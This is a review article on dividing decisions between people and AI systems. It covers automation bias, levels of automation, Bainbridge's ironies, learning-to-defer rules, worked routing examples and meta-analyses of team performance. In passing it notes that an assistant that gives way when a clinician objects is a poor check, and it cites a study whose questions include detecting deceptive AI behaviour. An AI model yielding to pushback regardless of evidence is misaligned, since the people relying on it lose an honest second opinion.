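# Human-AI teams for decision-making: how tasks are divided and who should shape the design

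## What is a human-AI decision team, and where does the idea come from?

A human-AI decision team is one or more people and an AI system whose combined outputs produce a decision. Examples include doctors working with software that also reads the scans, drivers who watch the road while the car steers, and benefit officials who use a program to sort claims by risk. Research on these teams grew out of human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) and the psychology of prediction. Researchers mainly study how to divide the work and whether the resulting team decides better than the people or the AI would alone.

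### One image, two readers

In breast-cancer screening, for example, a radiographer X-rays a patient's breasts, and the image goes to the hospital's reading station. Before a radiologist opens it, a program compares it with patterns extracted from thousands of earlier images with known outcomes. The program marks anything suspicious and attaches a score, say 80%. The radiologist looks at the image and the marks, and perhaps at last year's image, then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

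The clinic's rule that the program and the radiologist both read every image, and that the radiologist makes the final decision, is a task allocation. The clinic could instead have chosen deferral, in which the program alone clears the images with the lowest scores and passes the others to a person. In a car, control may also shift during the task, when the automation returns the steering to the driver. This is called a takeover, and it has no close parallel in reading a still image.

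When the program marks a spot that the radiologist would have passed over, she can follow the mark, adjust it or reject it. That choice is her reliance on the program. Trust is the attitude behind the behaviour, but the two don't always match, since a rushed radiologist may follow a program she distrusts. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the program when it is right and rejects its output when it is wrong. If she sees a tumour but dismisses it because the program left it unmarked, she shows automation bias, which means following wrong output against her own correct judgment or the available evidence. Under-reliance means giving correct marks less weight than their accuracy deserves, and its forms include algorithm aversion and automation neglect. An override is any departure from the program's output, whether or not it is wise. The program's score helps her only if it is calibrated,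 so that, for example, about 80% of the spots scored at 80% turn out to be cancer.

There are two standards for judging whether the program was worth buying. Augmentation means that the radiologist does better with the program than without it. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, is harder to reach because the pair has to beat both the radiologist alone and the program alone. If the radiologist alone gets 85 cases in 100 right, the program alone 92, and the two together 89, they have achieved augmentation but not synergy, because the program does better without the radiologist.

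The patient, who is the decision subject, sees none of this, but she is still a stakeholder. So are the managers who pay for the program and are accountable for it. Everything described so far depends on the context of use, meaning the users and their tasks, the scanners, the working conditions in the reading room and how the hospital organises its staff.

### Tool or teammate?

In the weak sense, a "team" only combines two outputs into one decision, while the strong sense requires partners who can observe, predict and direct one another. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked for two properties from the start of the design: users must be able to see what the system is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player”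 in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people work together. People's agreement to cooperate is mostly tacit, and they maintain it through subtle signals that they are still taking part. The mammogram program does not cooperate in this way. The radiologist can see its marks, but she cannot tell it that the bright patch is a surgical scar and have it reassess the image.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a teammate. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismissed the stock picture of a human hand shaking a robot hand as archaic and denied that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. His slides from the same year (Shneiderman, 2021) include the da Vinci surgical robot, with its maker's statement that the surgeon performs the operation by guiding the instruments from a console. *From Augmentation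 to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such ideas, links this objection to Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that designs should have plenty of both. Engineers used to assume that more automation meant less human control. A digital camera, for example, handles light and image stabilisation automatically, but the photographer still controls the picture. On Tong's reading, calling AI a teammate also blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

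Defenders of the word "teammate" mean less by it than Shneiderman fears. A contributor to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an online discussion among human-factors researchers, defined a teammate as a member of a mixed, interdependent team whose members have different roles and a common goal. This definition can include animals. The contributor also quoted a journal article's claim that a machine teammate does not have to be human-like or in control.

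This reply concedes most of what Shneiderman was attacking. It keeps the "common goal", which is awkward because a program that marks X-rays need not have a goal, even though the clinic does. The weak sense of "team" avoids this problem because it implies nothing about the program's goals or who is responsible for the result. The design question remains whichever word is used, since a surgeon needs to see and steer an instrument just as much as she would a partner. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) devotes a set of essays to it.

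### Who is better at what

The question of what to hand to the machine is older than the software. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, Fitts (1951), in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, which contained eleven short statements now known as the Fitts list. Six named abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day:

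- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns in light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

The other five went to the machines:

- responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- doing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
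- reasoning deductively, which included computation
- doing many different things at once

Read literally, the list is a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. But as de Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, the report also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and it recognised that costs, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. The warning was sound, since picking out faint signals and perceiving patterns were listed as human strengths in 1951 and the mammogram program now does both. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated, though other researchers have long objected that it treats people and machines as separable parts.

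Judgment was also on the human side, but three years later the psychologist Paul Meehl gave reason to doubt that it belonged there. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of using information about a person to predict, for instance, whether a parolee will reoffend: a clinician can weigh the facts in his head, or a clerk can put them into a formula. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

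He also described the case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the equation, because it leaves out a rare and decisive fact. This is the best argument for keeping a person in the decision, but it justifies an override only when the person can tell such facts from hunches. A radiologist who knows about a patient's operation last year may have such a fact, but a mere feeling that the spot looks harmless may not qualify. If she often overrides the formula on such feelings, she can lose its advantage.

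### Symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, drew on his own working day to divide tasks between people and computers. He recorded what he did in the hours he regarded as devoted to work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they were plotted. In one case he needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, and then a few seconds to see the answer. He argued that computers should take over that preparation, and that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

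Licklider hoped people could work closely enough with computers to think with them as they would with a colleague. Tong therefore traces the view of AI as a teammate back to him and describes his vision as a partnership of equals. That overstates it, at least for the early years Licklider was planning for, when he expected the computer to have a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. That part of his forecast has held up worst.

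Licklider also gave the human operator the standing job of handling very improbable situations when they occur. Meehl's broken leg is one such situation. Licklider noted that the probabilities of these situations often add up to far too much to ignore. He also described systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. The people in them did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

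### Levels of automation, and Bainbridge's ironies

By the 1970s engineers wanted finer distinctions than "manual" and "automatic". *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale in a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which a person steers with varying amounts of help from a computer. In the version that later authors usually give, the computer offers no help at level 1. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them down at 3 and recommends one at 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and always tells the person afterwards. At 8 it tells them only if they ask, and at 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

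The scale describes what the computer does, but gives little sense of what the person's job is like at the higher levels. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who worked on chemical plants and similar processes, published *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which explained why such jobs go wrong. Her starting point is that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks come down to watching the system and taking over when it fails.

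Taking over from the computer and monitoring it are both harder than they look. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again, and he has to step in just when something unusual is happening. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Asking the operator to check the computer's decisions also poses a logical difficulty, since the company installed the computer because it decides better than he does. At one plant, the operators switched the process back to manual during the night shift unless a manager was present.

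Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person. She based her argument on control rooms, where an operator may have seconds to act, while a radiologist has minutes. But her point about skill applies fairly well to radiology, because trainees will no longer practise on easy mammograms if a program clears them all.

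### Four stages

A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies these stages to the clinic under two task allocations.

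| Stage | Program marks, radiologist decides | Program clears the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radiographer takes the image; program and radiologist both receive it | Radiographer takes the image; the program receives every one, the radiologist only some |
| Analysing it | Program marks and scores; radiologist also searches the image | Program scores every image; radiologist searches those it passes on |
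| Choosing | Radiologist, in every case | Program for the images it clears, radiologist for the others |
| Acting | Staff send the all-clear or book more tests | Software sends the all-clear for cleared images; staff handle the others |

The same image-analysis software could be used in both columns. The columns differ most in the third stage, which affects the kind of mistake that nobody is there to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging any such arrangement first by its effect on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions. In screening, a wrong recall puts the patient through further tests and some anxious days, while a wrong all-clear may leave a cancer to grow.

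Some experimental evidence supports looking at the stages separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts automated, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of decisions helped them most while everything worked, but it hurt their recovery after a failure, much as Bainbridge would have expected. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options together than when either did so alone. A simulator study of thirty people cannot settle how radiologists should work, but the result is evidence against assuming that two contributors at one stage must be better than one.

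### What language models change

The mammogram program is a classifier, meaning it sorts each input into one of a few categories fixed in advance. An assistant built on a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text, fits the older schemes less well because its answers are open-ended. A hospital can count how often a classifier's marks are wrong, but it is not obvious how to score a paragraph about a scan that gets the spot right, gets its size wrong and leaves out the lymph nodes.

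The radiologist can also tell a general-purpose assistant about the scar and ask it to reconsider, which comes closer to the directability that Christoffersen and Woods wanted. But the answer may depend on how she words the question, and a system that gives way when she objects is a poor check on her judgment. Her knowledge of its weak points may also go out of date. Classifiers get new versions too, but the assistant's supplier may replace the underlying model often, and each update can change the errors she has learned to expect.

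Finally, an assistant connected to other software can act on a single typed request, which might have it fetch last year's images, compare them, draft the report and book the biopsy. These actions span all four stages, and the level of automation at each may depend on the wording of the request and which permissions the hospital's IT department enabled.

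## In what ways can a decision be divided between a person and an AI?

A hospital that buys a program for reading scans must still decide who looks first, who makes the final decision, and whether a person looks at every scan. Most ways of dividing a decision fit one of six arrangements. The AI can advise on every case, check a decision the person has already made, or draft a decision for the person to approve. The workplace can also divide the cases between the person and the AI, split each case into subtasks, or let the AI act while a person supervises. The same software may work in several of these arrangements, but the person's job differs considerably between them.

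### Six arrangements

When the AI advises on every case, as the mammogram program does, the radiologist reads as many images as before and also has to judge the program's output on each one. She needs a fair idea of where the program makes mistakes and where she does. This is hard to learn because in screening it may take a year or more to find out whether she or the program was right.

The hospital can reverse the order, so that she records her own reading before she sees the program's and looks again where they disagree. This protects her independent view, but she must still read every image in full, and the second look helps only if she changes her mind for good reasons. Some versions are selective. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system by Ma and colleagues (2023) that uses similar past cases to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When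 the estimate favors the person, the system either shows only its explanation or holds back its recommendation until the person has made a judgment.

When an AI drafts a decision for approval, the person becomes something like a proofreader. Suppose a benefit official receives a finished decision letter and has to click "approve" before it goes out, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. He can spot a wrong figure in the letter fairly easily. But if the letter leaves out the claimant's second job, he has to read the file to find out, which is the work the draft was meant to save. His manager can't easily tell how well he checks the letters either, because the log shows the same click whether or not he was careful.

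A team can sort its cases so that the AI decides some and the person decides the rest. A fixed rule can do the sorting (all claims above a certain sum go to an official), the person can hand over cases they consider routine, or the AI can pass on the cases it is likely to get wrong, which is called deferral. The person is then left with harder cases than average, often without advice, and never sees the others. Much of the responsibility moves to whoever sets the sorting rule.

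A person and an AI can split the subtasks, so that each does a different part of every case. The AI might measure a tumour and find last year's images while the radiologist interprets what she sees. She then has to build on measurements she did not make, and someone has to check that the parts still fit together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found only a handful of experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance.

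Finally, the AI can act while a person supervises. The person then needs steady attention and a skill she rarely uses, which were Bainbridge's concerns. Having the AI call on her when she is needed can help, but only if it can tell when that is. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models in a maze game. The model and a person each had a figure in the maze, and either figure could reach the target. On each turn the model could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without a recommended direction.

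Three of the four models solved nearly every maze when they played alone. In the shared game, these three gave the first move to the person in about 80% of the games where the person's route was shorter, and almost never in the others. The fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person largely regardless of who was closer. So a low rate of asking for help can reflect a sensible division of labour. But the only human players were four of the paper's authors, and the model could read both distances off the map. A model assisting a doctor can't look up what the doctor knows in the same way. Whenever a model gave up the first move, it also recommended a direction.

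### The argument for separate roles

An AI can advise a person on every case, which is probably the arrangement people picture first, but this approach has prominent critics in radiology. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, presents an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research. They argue that the radiologist and the AI should mostly stop reading the same image together. Rajpurkar says, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." Some ignore good suggestions and others rely on bad ones, and the AI's own errors make matters worse. Topol says that several recent studies of generative AI have failed to show the expected synergy with physicians.

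Their remedy is to give each side its own job, in one of three models:

- In the AI-first sequential model, the AI does the opening part of the work, such as assembling the patient's background from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the doctor-first sequential model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis and the AI does complementary work, such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
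- In the case allocation model, the department sorts cases by complexity and clarity. The AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest.

The two sequential models divide the subtasks of each case between the doctor and the AI, whereas case allocation divides up whole cases. In the doctor-first model, the AI takes over the paperwork and does not give a second opinion on the doctor's reading. A department can switch between models. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when it is teaching residents.

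The argument counts against joint reading, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad gains little from receiving it on every case. But someone still has to decide whether to trust the AI when the tasks are separated. If the AI clears normal scans alone, the department makes that decision once for all of them, when it chooses the cut-off, instead of the radiologist making it for each scan. The third model also keeps joint reading for the cases that go to both. And an AI that prepares the background can leave out last year's operation, which the radiologist then won't think to ask about. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics before anyone adopts the framework widely. The closest thing to a test of case allocation is the large Swedish trial of mammography screening, in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each image.

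### When should the AI pass a case on?

The simplest rule is for the AI to hand over any case it is unsure about. Computer scientists have studied versions of this rule since the 1950s as "rejection learning", in which a model incurs a fixed penalty for each case it declines to answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how well the person would handle those cases. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, and passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. The patient would have been better off with the model's unsure answer. The decision to hand over a case should therefore also depend on the person's strengths and weaknesses, and they called training a model to do this "learning to defer". Rejection learning is the special case in which the person is equally good at everything.

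The researchers tested the method on records of criminal defendants and patients, using a second computer model with some extra information and added noise in place of a human decision-maker. In one test, this simulated decision-maker was less accurate overall than the first model because its errors were concentrated in one group of people. The best combination of the two still did better than either alone, since the first model had learned to hand over more cases from the group that the simulated decision-maker handled well. The tests did not show how fatigue or noticing a change in their work might affect a person's decisions.

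Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the rule its standard form. Let *x* stand for everything the AI can see of a case, and count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. The expected loss is then just the probability of being wrong. The AI keeps the case when

*P*(AI wrong, given *x*) < *P*(person wrong, given *x*) + *c*(*x*)

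and otherwise passes it on. The last term, *c*(*x*), is the cost of asking the person, measured in the same units as an error. If asking costs 0.1, the hospital would rather accept one extra error than pay for more than ten consultations. Where a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, the hospital can replace the 0s and 1s with losses that reflect this, and the rule then compares those.

Applying the rule to every case gives the lowest total loss that any sorting on *x* can achieve. But nobody knows the two probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases that include the person's answers. One method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, and then to compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can go wrong when the task model has limited capacity or limited data. Its training should focus on the cases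 where the person is weak, but separate training also fits it to cases that it will pass on anyway. In a test on sorting pictures into ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of them and guessed on the rest, training the two parts together on 2,000 pictures gave about 70% accuracy, compared with about 62% for comparing separate confidence scores.

In one of their side results, combining a classifier with a simulated expert was less fair than using either alone. They had both flag offensive tweets, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets written in African-American English than other tweets. The gap in false-alarm rates was about 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert. It rose to about 45 when they compared confidence scores to decide which of the two should judge each tweet.

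Deferral is also limited because the AI can sort cases only by the information in its input, *x*. In Meehl's broken-leg example, the equation's prediction would have high confidence, so the AI would keep the case and the doctor who knows about the leg would never receive it. If the main reason for keeping a person in the decision is that she may know something missing from the AI's input, deferral can remove her from the cases where she does.

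### A thousand cases

In a made-up example of deferral, an AI has to decide 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 of them and gets 95% of those right, which is 760. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 60% of those right, which is 120. Alone, it gets 880 right. A person who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of case gets 850 right alone. If the AI decides the 800 and defers the 200 to the person, together they get 760 plus 170, or 930, right. This counts as synergy because it is more than either gets alone.

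The 200 consultations add 50 right answers, or one for every four consultations. This matches the formula. On the unsure cases, the AI's expected loss is 0.40 and the person's is 0.15, so passing a case to the person is worthwhile as long as the loss from asking is less than the difference, 0.25.

Changing either of two assumptions makes the team do worse than the AI alone, which gets 880 cases right. If the AI's confidence is uninformative, so that it is right 88% of the time in both groups, it gives 200 cases to someone slightly less accurate than itself, and the total falls to 874. If its confidence is as informative as before, but the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person and she gets only 55% of them right, the total is 870.

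| Assumption | AI alone | Person alone | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 95% and 60% right; person 85% on all | 880 | 850 | 930 |
| AI 88% right in both groups; person 85% on all | 880 | 850 | 874 |
| AI 95% and 60% right; person 85% and 55% | 880 | 790 | 870 |

In all three rows, the gain over the AI alone is the share of cases passed to the person multiplied by the difference in accuracy on those cases (the person's minus the AI's). A hospital that knows only that its radiologists are right 85% of the time and its program 88% cannot work out whether routing will help, because those figures are averages over all cases.

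### Routing on real questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured these quantities with real people. They put together 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 420 people recruited online also answered, at least three per question. After dropping one set that was too easy for the AI, Xu and colleagues tested several routing rules on 952 questions that they had not used to tune the rules.

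The AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rules got 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The study had almost no statistical power to detect an effect that small, so the result is best read as no demonstrated gain.

Part of the reason is that there was little to gain. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so no router could improve on the AI by more than 8.9 percentage points. But routing gains five points in the first version of the invented example, where the share is about the same (102 cases in 1,000, if the person and the AI make their errors independently). Xu and colleagues' routing rules got less than a twentieth of the gain a perfect router would have got, because they could not identify the questions that the AI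 got wrong and the people got right.

The results on the AI's least confident questions show why. The AI was right on only 37.7% of the 122 test questions of this kind, so its low confidence did identify questions it often got wrong. But people's majority answers were right on only 35.2% of them, which matches the third row of the table. The deception questions were closer to the second row, since the AI's confidence on them was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

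Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on these low-confidence questions in two ways. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. They gained 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The assistance brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's but did not make them much better at catching its errors, which they need to do for routing to help.

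The other method divided subtasks between the AI and people. The AI broke each question into about nine parts and answered them, people worked on the parts where its confidence was low, and the AI then assembled a final answer. This helped with questions that divide into separate look-ups and with questions about long texts, but it produced no correct answers on the 17 deception questions. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant in the conversation was being deceptive. Overall, the method was slightly less accurate than unaided people in the detailed results (26.3% against 28.4%), although Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that both methods improved human accuracy.

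The participants were lay people, and some of the questions needed a specialist, so the results are weak evidence about radiologists. Specialists may be far more accurate than the participants on cases where the AI is unsure, but a hospital would have to measure their accuracy on those cases to know.

### When neither has the whole picture

Even perfect routing limits accuracy, because each case gets either the AI's answer or the person's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A patient has one of four equally likely conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The AI knows one fact from the vital signs, and the doctor knows the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four conditions down to two and then has to guess, so no routing rule can be right more than half the time. But if the doctor tells the system what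 the patient said, the system can combine the two facts and be right every time.

They used this idea to build a method called "learning to ask". It trains one model that works alone and another that also takes the expert's input, which may be a diagnosis, a test result or a written note. The system requests this input for the cases where the predicted improvement is largest, up to a fixed number of requests. In their experiments, it did better than deferral when the expert could supply more than just an answer. The four-condition example is deliberately extreme, since real doctors and programs share much of their information, but it shows why a person and an AI can achieve more by combining what they know, even when routing each case to one of them would gain little.

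Another approach lets the AI limit the options and leaves the choice to the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game in which they had to contain a wildfire on a grid. On each turn, an AI scored the burning tiles that the player could put out. The system then offered only the tiles whose scores were close enough to the best one, after a small random adjustment, and greyed out the rest. A single setting controlled how close a score had to be, and it ranged from allowing any burning tile to allowing only the one the AI scored highest. The researchers used a search procedure to find the setting at which players performed best.

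Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it. The AI alone also did much better than unsupported players, but supported players beat it by over 2%. This is a small synergy, and the players did not have to work out when to trust the AI. However, they could not override it, even if they saw that the best move was greyed out. That may be acceptable in a game, but a doctor who knows about the broken leg needs the option that the system has removed.

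By contrast, *Should I stay or should I show?* leaves every decision, with every option, to the person. The system chooses only what information to show her in each case. She can still override it, but she must again judge what she is shown, which is what Rajpurkar and Topol objected to in joint reading.

### Moving a task changes the rest of the work

The sums in the invented example assume that the person who was right 85% of the time when she handled all 1,000 cases will be just as accurate when she gets only 200. Human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this kind of assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the format of the Fitts list. They objected that designers treat the allocation of tasks as substitution, as if a task could be moved from the person to the machine without changing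 anything else. In practice, the machine creates new tasks, such as setting it up and keeping track of what it is doing, and it changes how people do the tasks they keep. Dekker and Woods therefore thought that designers should spend less time on who does what and more on how the person and the machine will work together.

A study of deferral now provides some evidence for this. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral changes the mix of cases a person receives. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class, three standard methods passed on roughly a tenth of all images but 38% to 48% of the rare ones. They then had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy pictures as smooth or not smooth. Some got a balanced set, and others got a set in which one type heavily outnumbered the other, as a deferring system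 might produce.

People with the lopsided sets were less accurate on the more common type, whichever type it was. This is surprising, because research on airport screening and mammography suggests that people miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a reasonable mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, like students who have ticked "C" five times in a row. If that is right, telling people what mix to expect might help. The participants were lay people sorting galaxies, so the finding may not apply to radiologists, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the router can use a fixed number for a person's accuracy.

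In the invented example, the person's accuracy on the 200 unsure cases could fall from 85% to 60% before routing did worse than the AI alone. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) has the router keep a running count of the person's workload, model how her performance changes with it, and stay within upper and lower limits on how much work she gets. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a queue, so every case the AI passes on takes up some of their limited capacity for review. It also points out that when nobody reviews the cases the AI keeps, nobody learns whether its answers were right. The AI's accuracy may change too. If it slipped from 95% to 90% on the confident cases, the hospital would get 40 more errors per 1,000 cases and might not notice unless it had people check a sample of those cases.

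These methods address the objection by including more of the person's situation in the formula. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues responded differently in *Coactive Design* (2014), a method for designing robots that work with people. They agreed that designers shouldn't start by handing out separate tasks, and proposed starting from interdependence, the ways in which each party's work depends on the other's. Their interdependence analysis is a table in which the designer breaks the job into small steps and lists what each step requires. For every step, she rates how well each party could do it: fully, fully but not reliably, only with help, or not at all. She also rates the support the other party could give, which might make the step faster or more reliable, or might be indispensable.

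The Fitts list has no ratings for support. For example, the program can compare this year's mammogram with last year's, but not reliably, because a surgical scar may look like a change in the tissue. The radiologist can't compare thousands of images as fast, but she can make the step more reliable because she knows about the operation. A designer who only asked who was better at comparing images would give the step to the program. With the support ratings, the designer also asks what the program and the radiologist have to exchange. The radiologist must be able to see which region the program has compared, predict when a scar will mislead it, and direct it to leave the scar out. These are close to the properties that Christoffersen and Woods wanted, but the designer now has a specific list of them for each step.

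Johnson's team used the method to build the operator's controls for a simulated rescue robot, and in 2013 took first place in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. We can't tell from one team's win how much the method contributed and how much the engineers did. The method is also laborious, and its ratings are the designer's own judgments, which go out of date when the software changes. It doesn't replace the calculations needed to route cases, either. A screening service with too few radiologists still has to decide which images no radiologist will read, and to do that it needs to know how often the program and the radiologist are each wrong on those images.

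## When does the team decide better than its best member?

In experiments so far, human-AI teams have on average made worse decisions than the better of their two members alone, although people with an AI tend to decide better than people without one. The clinic in the opening example, where the program got 92 cases in 100 right and the pair got 89, is therefore fairly typical. But results vary a great deal between experiments, and some teams decide better than either member alone.

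### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different scales, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

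The teams did better than people alone by *g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI, a small loss of *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the teams did better than their better member by *g* = 0.19, but this gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

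On average, the team beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers got 69%. In another task, classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% alone, the AI again got 73%, and together they got 90%.

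Both tasks probably left room for synergy. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, a team that was right whenever either member was right would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Participants achieved most of the possible gain on the birds and none on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. This hypothesis fits the experiments, since in more than 95% of the arrangements a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

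There was some reason to hope that the loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Nearly all the experiments also predated the wide use of large language models.

### The update for generative AI

The same three researchers have now repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents carry out the analysis and keep it up to date by searching for papers, screening and reading them, and extracting the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the studies in the earlier analysis.

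The results look similar to the earlier ones. Teams beat people alone by *g* = 0.53 but fell short of their better member by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the interval overlaps the earlier one and the tasks and people differ. But more capable AI has not produced synergy by itself.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes can be used to measure synergy, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI.

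Teams did better, on both standards, in experiments where the person and the AI divided the labour, for instance by taking different subtasks. This supports Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles in radiology, but only weakly, because the researchers tested many overlapping features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments that divided the labour may also have used tasks that are easy to divide. In the 2024 analysis, teams gained 0.22 on average in the few experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, which could have been chance.

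The automation is another reason for caution. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, checked 30 more. The second agent agreed with the first on 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the numbers, but two models can misread a paper in the same way, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask for larger independent audits.

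The effects also varied so much between experiments that the averages can't predict how a particular hospital's team would do. When the researchers left out eight outliers from the 54 synergy experiments, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. For augmentation, gains were larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The true benefit to people could therefore be less than 0.53.

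### Correcting each other's errors

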